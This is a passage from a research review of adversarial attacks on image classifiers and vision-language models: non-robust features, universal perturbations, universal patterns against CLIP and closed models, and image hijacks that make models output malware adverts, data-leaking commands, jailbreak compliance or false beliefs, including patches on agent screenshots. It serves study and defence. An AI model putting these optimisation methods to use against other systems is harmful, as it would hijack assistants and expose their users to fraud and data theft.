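Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. Photographs may contain faint patterns that help to predict the correct label but mean nothing to a person. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns, and an attacker can add or remove them with small changes.

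They call these patterns "non-robust features", where a "feature" is any number computed from the picture, not necessarily a direction in activation space. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(u) over pictures u is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker changes each picture in the most damaging way the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

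Their main experiment checks whether adversarial noise contains such patterns:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Take each training picture, choose a target class, and add a small change that makes the classifier give that label.
3. Relabel the picture as the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures only, then test it on normal pictures with correct labels.

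Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. When the researchers chose the target classes at random, the new classifier still reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal test pictures. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%.

In a harder version, all the pictures in a class, such as dogs, got the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from the visible animal would then get the test pictures wrong. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy on them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% for the first and 33.4% for the harder one.

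The fixed-label experiment matters because the random-label one has a flaw. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) showed that the added noise can also contain weak traces of robust patterns, which could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-label experiment. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that fixed labels rule this out, because the robust patterns then point to the wrong answer.

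Not all adversarial noise is like this. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) optimised changes to pictures so that they fooled one classifier but not ten others trained separately on the same data. The changes fooled the target classifier 98.6% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with these changes, the new classifier scored 2.5% on normal pictures, against 23.7% with standard attacks in the same set-up. Engstrom and colleagues accept that both kinds of noise exist.

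Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by measuring how much an attack on one classifier changed the average answer of four others. About 40% of successful attacks had little effect on the others at a budget of 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Larger attacks therefore mostly exploit something that separately trained classifiers share. That could be a pattern in the data, or it might be similar overlaps between features that networks develop when trained on the same data.

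### Where the two explanations differ

If interference is the main cause, a network with no superposition should be hard to attack even when trained on ordinary photographs, whereas if the main cause is predictive patterns in the data, it should remain vulnerable because it would still benefit from using them. The toy network was robust when it had one dimension per class, but its artificial task had no hidden patterns to exploit. Its vulnerability when it had more classes than dimensions must therefore have come from interference. Neither result shows which cause matters more in photographs.

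The opposite test changes the data and keeps the network's design fixed. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly the patterns a robust classifier uses. Ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network, as their explanation predicts. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy under attack at a budget of 3/255 rose from 3.7% to 42.2%. At 8/255 it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. The data clearly matter, but different data may also lead a network to store fewer features or arrange them differently, so the result doesn't rule out superposition.

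Another disagreement is over what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define fragility in terms of the data and the attacker's budget, so a pattern is equally fragile in every network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile in one where it overlaps them. Researchers could test this by training networks on the same photographs with different amounts of superposition in every layer, but they can't yet control those amounts.

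The relabelling experiment is harder to explain through interference alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the noise contains combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn from these combinations. This works only if the new network arranges its features much as the old one did, since otherwise the combinations would not match its features. The data might well produce similar arrangements. If so, both explanations could be partly right, with the data supplying the predictive patterns and superposition making some of them easy to trigger.

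The reason a feature responds to noise matters to an attacker who wants to activate only that feature. If the noise contains a pattern that normally accompanies dogs, the "dog" feature is responding to evidence the model learned to use, and the model's behaviour is likely to change accordingly. If the feature moves through interference, many unrelated features move with it and may change the output in ways the attacker didn't choose. Comparing the features active in an attacked picture with those active in real photographs of the target would help distinguish these cases. Gorton and Lewis report how many features their attacks activated, but not which ones.

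## One noise pattern that fools an image classifier on most pictures

An attacker can exploit a network's response to noise without knowing why the network responds that way. Researchers first made meaningless pictures that a classifier labels with high confidence, then found single noise patterns that each change its answer on most photographs. Making the classifier give most photographs one chosen label is harder, especially when the attacker doesn't have its weights.

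### Static that a classifier labels with confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to create pictures. Their main target was AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The algorithm kept the highest-scoring picture so far for each category. At each step, it randomly altered one of these pictures and ran the result through AlexNet. The new picture replaced the current best in any category where it scored higher.

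The score is AlexNet's percentage confidence in each of its 1,000 categories. The percentages always add up to 100, so AlexNet can't classify a picture as belonging to none of the categories.

In one version of the experiment, the algorithm started from static and altered colour values one by one, so the results still looked like static. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. The patterned pictures worked much better:

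| Type of picture | Rounds of evolution | Median confidence across categories |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Patterned | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Static reached at least 99% confidence in only 45 of the 1,000 categories. This was at least partly because of the search method, since Nguyen and colleagues could also produce mostly unrecognisable pictures with 99.99% confidence by following gradients. A small network for handwritten digits was easier to fool, and both types of picture reached a median confidence of 99.99% on it within 200 rounds.

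Many of the patterned pictures contain features of their category. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly. AlexNet was therefore responding partly to features it had learned to use, some of which people can recognise once they know the label.

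The evolutionary search needs only confidence scores, so it would work on any service that reports them, even without access to the weights. The pictures also partly carried over to other networks. A second network with the same design but a different random starting point gave the same label to about 64% of them, although both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave matching labels to 17% to 21% of the pictures.

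Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the ImageNet classifier with 9,000 patterned pictures in a new category for fooling images. Its median confidence on newly evolved pictures dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of pattern-making network into the new category. It had apparently learned to detect how the pictures were made, which wouldn't necessarily help against other kinds of noise. For the digit classifier, even 15 rounds of retraining made no difference.

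### A single change for all photographs

These pictures replace the whole input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, instead looked for one faint pattern δ that an attacker could add to any photograph u. The pattern has to stay within the perturbation budget and meet this condition:

label(u + δ) ≠ label(u) for at least a chosen share of photographs

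They set the budget to 10 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, about 4% of the range. The share of photographs whose label changes is the fooling rate. Their procedure builds the pattern up gradually:

1. Start with an empty pattern and a set of 10,000 training photographs.
2. Add the current pattern to a photograph. If the label changes, move on to the next photograph.
3. If it doesn't, calculate the smallest further change that would take this photograph across a decision boundary, and add that change to the pattern.
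4. Trim the pattern back to the budget.
5. Repeat for all the photographs, several times if necessary, until the fooling rate is high enough.

Each addition is designed for one photograph, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will help with the others. Even so, the patterns worked on most of 50,000 photographs that the procedure had not used. The table also gives the fooling rates when the researchers tried each pattern on the five other networks:

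| Network used to make the pattern | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The fooling rate is a generous measure because it counts any change of label, even from one breed of dog to another. In a separate test on CaffeNet that limited the pattern's overall length, random noise changed 10% of labels, while a universal pattern of the same length changed 85%. The fooling rates between networks are therefore probably well above what random noise would achieve, although the researchers give this baseline for only one network.

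Finding a universal pattern doesn't require much data. With 500 photographs, one for every two categories, the procedure found a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs. Processing the photographs in a different order produced different patterns, and the cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1, so a filter that recognised one pattern could easily miss another.

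Retraining helped only a little. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on photographs with universal patterns added, a newly computed pattern fooled it on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the rate rose to 80.0%.

### Shared directions and dominant labels

Small changes can add up across many colour values, but that alone doesn't explain why the same changes work on different photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the shortest alteration that would change the label of each of many photographs. If these alterations pointed in unrelated directions, a universal pattern would have to be about as long as effective random noise, which is roughly 20,000 units for these classifiers by the square-root rule that Fawzi and colleagues proved. The universal patterns were only 2,000 units long, which suggests that the directions are related.

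The alterations lie mostly in a small number of dimensions. To test whether this mattered, the researchers took the 100 most important dimensions and picked a random direction within them. A change of 2,000 units in that direction fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise and 85% for the optimised pattern. Shared directions therefore explain part of the optimised pattern's success, and the rest comes from choosing a good direction among them.

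The pattern pushed GoogLeNet's wrong answers towards a few labels. The researchers recorded which label most photographs in each of the 1,000 categories received once the pattern was added, and the same few labels came up for most categories. The attack was designed only to cause errors, and nobody had chosen which labels would result. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy unusually large regions of the space of possible pictures.

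### The pattern as the feature and the photograph as the noise

Dominant labels suggest that, to the classifier, a universal pattern may look like something specific. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) examined this by running the photograph alone, the pattern alone and their sum through the same network. It compared the logits, the 1,000 raw scores that the network converts into confidence percentages.

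Their measure is the Pearson correlation. If aᵢ is the score of category i for one input, cᵢ is its score for the sum, and ā and c̄ are the averages over all categories, then

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √[Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄)²]

A value of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The input with the higher correlation contributes more to the result for the sum.

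To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and added the two photographs in each pair together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. The measure correctly identified which one in 96% of these cases.

They then tried different kinds of noise on VGG-19. With moderate random noise, the scores for the photograph and for the sum of photograph and noise had a correlation of 0.91, so the photograph still determined the result. With a universal pattern optimised for the label "sea lion", the photograph's correlation with the sum fell close to zero, while the pattern's was much higher. Universal patterns without a target also dominated the photograph, but less strongly. The researchers conclude that the pattern acts as the feature and the photograph as background noise.

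When noise was optimised for a single photograph, the classifier's scores for the noise alone had little to do with its scores for the photograph and noise combined, yet the noise still changed the label. Such noise apparently works only in combination with the photograph it was made for, whereas a universal pattern does not depend on a particular photograph.

Part of this result follows from the attack's success. If adding a pattern makes the classifier label almost every photograph "sea lion", the scores for the altered photographs can't depend very much on the originals. The pattern also produces similar scores on its own, which is more informative. But the correlation compares outputs, so it doesn't show which internal features the pattern activates or whether real sea lions activate the same ones.

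The claim that photographs are just noise also has limits. Zhang and colleagues got worse results from optimising patterns on plain white pictures or random noise than on real photographs. The pattern has to overcome the kinds of structure found in photographs, and random noise doesn't contain enough of that structure to optimise against.

### A wrong label and a chosen label

If the photographs are only a background, an attacker should be able to optimise a pattern on almost any collection of them. Zhang and colleagues used everyday scenes from MS-COCO, a collection the classifiers had not been trained on. For each photograph, the quantity to minimise was

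max(highest score of any other label − score of the target label, −κ)

For each photograph, the search raises the target label's score until it exceeds every other label's score by the margin κ. It then stops adjusting the noise for that photograph and works only on those still short of the margin. In the version that generally worked best, the search follows the gradient of the target's score alone and uses the other scores only to determine when to stop.

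The results for "sea lion" separate two kinds of success, with the same budget of 10 steps out of 255:

| Pattern made on | Tested on | Any wrong label | "Sea lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 93.6% | 82.9% |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 | 80.5% | 70.2% |
| AlexNet | AlexNet | 90.5% | 49.6% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 83.4% | 44.5% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 83.0% | 13.7% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 55.1% | 1.6% |
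| GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 36.7% | 0.01% |

With access to the weights, an attacker could get the chosen label on half to four fifths of photographs. On a different network, the pattern still caused many errors but almost never produced the chosen label, except between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have very similar designs. About one in a thousand of the test photographs shows a sea lion, so one would expect a rate near 0.1% without any attack. If a study reported only wrong labels, the pattern from GoogLeNet would look like a moderately successful attack on VGG-16, even though it practically failed to steer that network to the chosen label.

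### Universal patterns for image-text encoders

Much of the recent work targets CLIP and similar image-text encoders. Vision-language models often process images with these encoders, so a pattern that works on many of them could affect many products.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, optimised one pattern on a pool of 64 CLIP encoders, with a budget of 12/255. At each step the method used 16 of them, favouring those that the pattern had so far failed to fool. The researchers then tested the pattern on nine encoders outside the pool. They define success as the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% would count as 75%. Average success over eight picture collections grew with the size of the pool:

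| Encoders in the pool | Average success | Success on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% |

Doubling the pool from 32 to 64 added little, which suggests the method was approaching its limit. An older pattern made with three ordinary classifiers and no CLIP encoder still averaged 50.8% in the same tests. The vulnerability that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found therefore extends to a newer type of model trained in a different way.

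Many of these patterns look to people like buildings mixed with fragments of text, but the CLIP encoders match them to unrelated concepts, including cheese. A pattern's visible structure is a poor guide to what the model detects in it.

These patterns succeed less often when the attacker has only one encoder and the target model is less similar to it. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimised a pattern on one CLIP encoder and measured how often it stopped models from finding the right caption for a picture. The image pattern alone succeeded 80% of the time on the original encoder and 67% on a CLIP encoder with a different design. On ALBEF and TCL, two image-text models trained with other methods, it succeeded 20% and 24% of the time. The headline figures for these two models are about twice as high, but those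 attacks also changed a word in each caption.

All these attacks aim to disrupt the model. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) describes a universal pattern with the same aim, for software that tracks objects through videos. The attacker needs the model's weights to optimise the pattern, but needs no access to the model afterwards.

To make a classifier give a chosen label, some researchers use separate noise for each photograph instead of one shared pattern. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* that photographs vary too much for one pattern to be both faint and precise. They train a network to produce noise that moves the encoder's output vector for each photograph close to the vector of a "threat image" the attacker has chosen. A classifier that receives only this vector will then tend to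 give the photograph the threat image's label, even if the attacker has never seen the classifier.

The attack almost always succeeded when the attacker's photographs and the classifier's came from the same collection. When the attacker used CIFAR-10 and the classifier sorted photographs of animals, the average success rate fell to 61%, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. This attack is closer to steering through internal features than the attacks on labels are, because it targets a set of activations, which then determines the label. But the noise imitates the whole activation vector of another picture, so the experiment doesn't isolate any single concept. The attacker also needs the encoder's weights, and the encoders in the study were small.

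Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, show that a shared pattern can push photographs towards a chosen target even on models whose weights are secret. They optimised one pattern per target picture on several open encoders, with a budget of 16/255, and tested the patterns on commercial models that describe images in text. An attempt counted as a success if an automatic judge rated the similarity between the descriptions of the altered photograph and the target picture above 0.3.

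On GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, the success rate for new photographs was 9.0% when the researchers optimised the pattern on two photographs and 61.7% when they used 20. An earlier method that makes noise for individual photographs reached 93.0% on those photographs but 3.3% on others, so optimising on a varied set matters a great deal. The rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Only 9.9% of GPT-4o's descriptions contained all three keywords that annotators had chosen for the target, compared with 2.2% for a Claude model.

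## Images altered to make vision-language models say chosen words

An image classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels, but a vision-language model answers in sentences. An attacker can therefore try to make it say exact words, such as a web address or a false claim. When researchers optimise a picture directly for a sentence, an open model may produce that sentence almost every time. The attack works much less well when the noise comes from a separate network that wasn't trained for that sentence.

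### Optimising a picture for a phrase

A vision-language model writes its reply one token at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. Let the target phrase consist of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, let u be the picture and let δ be the change to it. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

L(δ) = −Σ_q Σ_t log p(yₜ | u + δ, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over the tokens of the phrase, and the outer sum runs over many questions q. Each term is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the next token of the phrase, given the altered picture, the question and the earlier tokens. If each token in a six-token phrase has a probability of 1%, the whole phrase has a probability of one in a trillion, and the loss for that question is 27.6. Raising each token's probability to 95% raises the phrase's probability to about 74% and cuts the loss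 to 0.3.

The loss is summed over questions because a picture optimised only for "Describe this image" might fail when a user types "What is this?". With enough different questions, the search favours changes that work whatever the user asks. The gradient passes from the words back through the language model and the image encoder to the colour values. A low loss means the phrase is likely, but doesn't show which internal features produced it.

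### Direct attacks and what they counted as success

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, used this approach on LLaVA, an open model that joins a CLIP image encoder to the language model LLaMA-2. They tried four attacks, each with its own definition of success:

- **Exact sentence:** the reply had to match a sentence advertising a download from malware.com, character for character.
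- **Leaked text:** the reply had to be a valid command that would email the user's message to the attacker.
- **Jailbreak:** the model had to make a reasonable effort to fulfil a harmful request that its training should make it refuse. The researchers judged this by hand.
- **False belief:** the answer had to be consistent with the Eiffel Tower having moved to Rome. The researchers judged the answers to 20 questions by hand.

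The questions in the tests were not among those used to optimise the pictures. Success depended heavily on the perturbation budget:

| Budget | Exact sentence | Leaked text | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
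| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

Bailey and colleagues report success rates above 80% for all four attacks, but the false-belief attack reached that level only when there was no limit on how much the image could change. The attack that makes the model output an exact sentence is the clearest case of injection. Requiring an exact match is a strict test, and a GCG suffix optimised for the same sentence scored only 13.5%, mostly because the model added other words after the sentence.

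The jailbreak became less successful without a limit. Its loss rewarded an opening such as "Sure, here is how", in the hope that the model would then answer the request. The researchers suspect that the strongest images made the model reproduce the opening without the answer. An attack can therefore achieve a very low loss without producing the behaviour the attacker wanted.

No single phrase could serve as the target for the false belief, so the researchers recorded the probabilities LLaVA produced when a written instruction placed the tower in Rome, then optimised a picture to reproduce those probabilities without the instruction. They had also tried informally to make the picture's internal vectors resemble those of the instruction, as an earlier group had. Neither group matched the vectors closely enough to change the model's behaviour much, apparently because pictures and text occupy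 different regions of the model's activation space.

The successful images made LLaVA repeat a sentence and also affected its answer to a related question. When asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower, it named the Tiber. This is consistent with the noise activating a representation of the tower being in Rome, but Bailey and colleagues didn't measure the model's features.

Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, optimised one image per model to produce "Sure, here it is" in response to 150 questions, a third of them harmful. In a second version, the target varied among several agreeable openings. They then tested the images on SafeBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, rated unsafe:

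| Model | No attack | Phrase inserted as text | Image, one phrase | Image, several phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 40.1% | 20.5% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.9% | 14.7% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4% | 16.0% | 48.3% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 45.3% | 43.2% | 87.3% |

These rates count harmful replies, whether or not they contain the target phrase, so they don't measure how often the model produced it. Jain and colleagues treat three aims as separate optimisation problems: moving the output away from the correct one, moving it towards a chosen one, and making harmful content likely. Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised for a chosen output but scored the replies for harmful content.

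On Phi and LLaVA, the one-phrase image worked no better than inserting the phrase as text at the start of the reply, so its effect there might come entirely from making the reply begin with agreement. On Llama and Qwen, the image worked about three times as well as the inserted text, so it must have influenced more than the opening words.

The rates also depend on the judge. When the researchers compared Llama Guard with a panel of judges on replies to a different attack, Llama Guard rated 16.1% of Phi's replies unsafe, while the panel rated 3.8% unsafe. For LLaVA, the panel rated 38.4% of replies unsafe, compared with Llama Guard's 28.9%.

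### VisInject's two stages

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, combined two existing methods to try to let an attacker hide a phrase in ordinary photographs without running a new search for each photograph.

In the first stage, they used the method of Rahmatullaev and colleagues to optimise a "phrase image", which doesn't look like a photograph. They chose seven target phrases, including "visit www.example.com", "tell me your card number" and "the election was rigged and stolen". They optimised an image for each phrase on each of three groups of models, which gave 21 phrase images.

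The second stage used AnyAttack, a network that other researchers had trained to turn one image into faint noise that can be added to another. Its encoder, a version of CLIP, summarises the phrase image as a vector of 768 numbers. Its decoder converts this vector into noise, which Liu and Lao limited to 16/255 and added to an ordinary picture. They used seven pictures: a dog, a cat, a pop group, a shipping bill, a web page, a code editor and a chat window. In total, they made 147 altered pictures.

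The models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, BLIP-2, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B and Qwen2-VL-2B, all open and all small. The smallest group contained the first two, the next added DeepSeek-VL, and the largest contained all four. Liu and Lao asked each model in a group 15 ordinary questions about each picture, before and after the alteration. The number of response pairs is therefore

7 phrases × 7 pictures × (2 + 3 + 4) models × 15 questions = 6,615

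They scored disruption and injection separately. A pair counted as disrupted if a text-comparison program scored the similarity of the two replies below 0.85, where 1 means identical. For injection, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked for content related to the target phrase that appeared only in the reply to the altered picture. It graded each case as confirmed (the exact phrase or close to it), partial (something of the same kind, such as "account number" for "card number"), weak (a fragment of the theme) or none.

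### Many changed replies, few chosen phrases

The program counted 66.4% of the pairs as disrupted. Only 50 pairs, or 0.756%, contained any trace of the target. Of these, 31 were weak, 17 were partial and two were verbatim or nearly so. The results varied by model:

| Model | Pairs | Disrupted | Any trace of the target | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100% | 20 pairs (0.9%) | 2 pairs |
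| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 23 pairs (1.6%) | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100% | 7 pairs (1.0%) | 0 |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The overall disruption rate of 66.4% averages a rate of about 99.5% on three of the models with zero on BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs. BLIP-2's share of the pairs also explains why disruption rose from 50.0% to 66.2% and then 74.7% as Liu and Lao optimised on two, three and four models. They conclude that a larger group broadens the attack, but BLIP-2 supplied half, a third and a quarter of the pairs in those groups. If every other reply changed and BLIP-2's never did, the rates would be 50%, 66.7% and 75%.

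Liu and Lao report no control with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the disruption depends on the optimisation. The program's threshold for disruption is easy to cross, because a slight change to the picture can alter one early word in a long reply, and everything after that word may then differ too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also graded the change in meaning, and rated it substantial or complete in 46.6% of pairs. On Qwen2-VL-2B, where the program counted every reply as disrupted, the figure was 56.2%. These grades are a better measure than the program's count, but they also need a random-noise baseline.

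The count of injections may be slightly too low, because on a sample of 110 pairs DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed some partial and weak cases that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified and counted none that Claude had rejected. The paper sometimes calls Claude a human labeller, but this check compares two language models.

Some of the 50 cases may also be coincidences. In one of the confirmed cases, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had to extract the text from a screenshot of Python code. It transcribed the original correctly, but said the altered version looked like a web browser and gave the address http://www.example.com. That address is a standard placeholder, so a model that can't read what appears to be a browser might well invent it without the attacker's influence. The partial case that the paper describes in detail has a similar problem. DeepSeek-VL mistook the altered shipping bill for a payment receipt and mentioned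 an account number, which most payment receipts would include.

Liu and Lao scored each reply only for its own target phrase, but their existing data could also be used to test whether the noise encodes a specific phrase. It does not if pictures made for the advertising phrase produce "www.example.com" or "account number" as often as pictures made for those phrases do.

### Where the phrase was lost

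Liu and Lao tested each model with pictures derived from phrase images optimised on that same model, so poor transfer between models can't explain the low injection rate. They tried the pictures on a model they hadn't been optimised for only once, in a manual test on GPT-4o, which failed. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing gradient-based image jailbreaks generally transfer poorly.

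They attribute much of the loss to the second stage, arguing that AnyAttack's decoder keeps a phrase's general theme but erases its exact words. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it, because they never showed the phrase images directly to the models. The reported results would fit phrase images that produced the target in 80% of replies, which would mean the second stage erased nearly all of the effect, or in 1% of replies, which would mean the first stage had already failed.

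There is still good reason to suspect the second stage. The search for a phrase image changes colour values to make the two, three or four models in the group more likely to write the phrase, but it doesn't require AnyAttack's CLIP encoder to represent that phrase. The encoder may summarise the image as an abstract texture, in which case the decoder never receives the phrase. Disruption was also nearly the same for all seven phrases, between 66.2% and 66.5%, as expected if the noise disturbed the models in a general way.

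The difference between VisInject and the direct attacks is less surprising given what each study tested. At the same budget of 16/255, Bailey and colleagues got an exact sentence from LLaVA 99% of the time, but they tested the image they had optimised. Liu and Lao tested noise that AnyAttack had generated from the optimised image, and they had not optimised that noise itself to make the phrase likely. The models also differed, but VisInject's low rate is mainly evidence about its two-stage method rather than about how well images can inject phrases in general.

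Liu and Lao also argue that published success rates of 60% to 80% mix disruption with injection. They are right that a single rate can hide the difference, but the criticism doesn't fit one of their main examples, the attack by Rahmatullaev and colleagues. Liu and Lao give its highest rate as 81%, but that study counted unsafe replies, not changed ones. The criticism also doesn't apply to the exact-sentence test of Bailey and colleagues, because a reply that merely changed would have failed it.

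### Why BLIP-2 didn't react

BLIP-2 showed no drift in any of its 2,205 pairs, although it was in every group of models used in the optimisation. Liu and Lao suggest three possible reasons. AnyAttack may have removed whatever part of the signal affected BLIP-2. BLIP-2 may have filtered out the noise, since it shrinks each picture to half its width and height and then condenses it into 32 vectors with a component called a Q-Former. Or the search may have concentrated on the other models because they had larger gradients. They propose that designs like the Q-Former could serve as a defence.

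The paper's appendix contains a simpler explanation. BLIP-2 only repeated the question, whether the picture was original or altered. Because its replies didn't depend on the picture, they can't show whether the noise affected how the model processed it, so the result isn't evidence that BLIP-2 is robust.

A direct attack did work on another version of BLIP-2, which has a Q-Former and a different language model, Vicuna-13B. In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) optimised pictures to make 66 derogatory sentences likely outputs, then gave the model prompts from a collection designed to test for toxic language. An automatic classifier flagged 33.7% of the replies as toxic or similar when the picture was unaltered, and 62.8% when it was altered within a budget of 16/255. Raising the budget to 64/255 made no real difference (61.5%). The researchers' own method, which penalises large changes but sets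 no fixed limit, reached 69.2%.

This success rate measures the tone of the replies, so a reply could count as a success without containing any of the 66 sentences. Still, the result shows that a Q-Former doesn't necessarily stop this kind of attack. Mia and Amini also optimised pictures for a set of responses about transport. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes an altered picture of a traffic light that led BLIP-2 to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket.

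### Choosing what the model sees

Disrupting a model's output is easier than making it produce chosen content, even when researchers optimise the noise for each picture. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the image encoder, which contains between 1.6% and 18% of the weights in the four open models they used. Their targeted attack reduced the squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the altered picture and a target picture, while their untargeted attack moved the output as far as possible from that for the original picture.

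They used 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, so the attack might have to turn a dog in a meadow into a bedside lamp. Each model described the altered picture in one sentence, and a small language model judged whether the description matched the target or, for the untargeted attack, differed from that of the original. At the smallest budget, 5% of the colour range or about 13/255, the success rates were:

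| Model | Any different description | Description of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

Quadrupling the budget raised the targeted rate on Qwen to 25.0% but left Phi at 1.6%. However, Phi gave unsafe replies 93.4% of the time when Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised through the whole model, so attacking the encoder alone can miss weaknesses that attacking the complete model reveals.

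This method can work where the attempt to imitate a written instruction failed, probably because the target is also an image and lies in the same region of activation space. Like the attack by Lei and colleagues, it copies the encoder's whole output rather than isolating a single concept.

### Assistants that read screenshots

Some AI agents look at screenshots to operate a computer or browse the web. An attacker who controls an advertisement on a page controls part of the screenshot, but can't alter the rest. Bailey and colleagues tested this situation by optimising a square patch within LLaVA's input picture. They allowed any colours inside the patch, so it was visible to people. In some tests the patch stayed in one place, and in others its position was random:

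| Patch | Share of the picture | Exact sentence | Leaked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 40 pixels wide | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed, 60 pixels wide | 7% | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed, 80 pixels wide | 13% | 100% | 79% |
| Random position, 120 pixels wide | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Random position, 160 pixels wide | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Random position, 200 pixels wide | 80% | 99% | 36% |

A patch the size of a small advertisement could make LLaVA output a fixed sentence if the attacker knew exactly where the patch would appear. If the position varied, the patch had to cover about half the picture. These patches also developed recognisable text and objects, so they were no longer pure noise. LLaVA's input was only 224 pixels wide, too coarse to read most web pages, so the results may not carry over to agents that process detailed screenshots.

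VisInject offers more recent evidence from pictures that resemble what an agent would see. Traces of the target appeared about as often with the bill and the three screenshots (29 in 3,780 pairs, or 0.77%) as with the three photographs (21 in 2,835, or 0.74%). The chat window produced none, fewer than any photograph. Liu and Lao conclude that injections cluster on screenshots and documents, where a web address or account number would fit naturally, but these totals don't support that for injections in general. Both confirmed cases did come from the code screenshot, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

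Neither study gave the model any tools, so the tests measured only what it wrote. If a leaked-text attack succeeded against an agent that automatically runs the commands in its replies, the agent would send the email. If the agent had to ask the user to approve each message, the user could stop it.

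## Nonsense suffixes that make chat models comply

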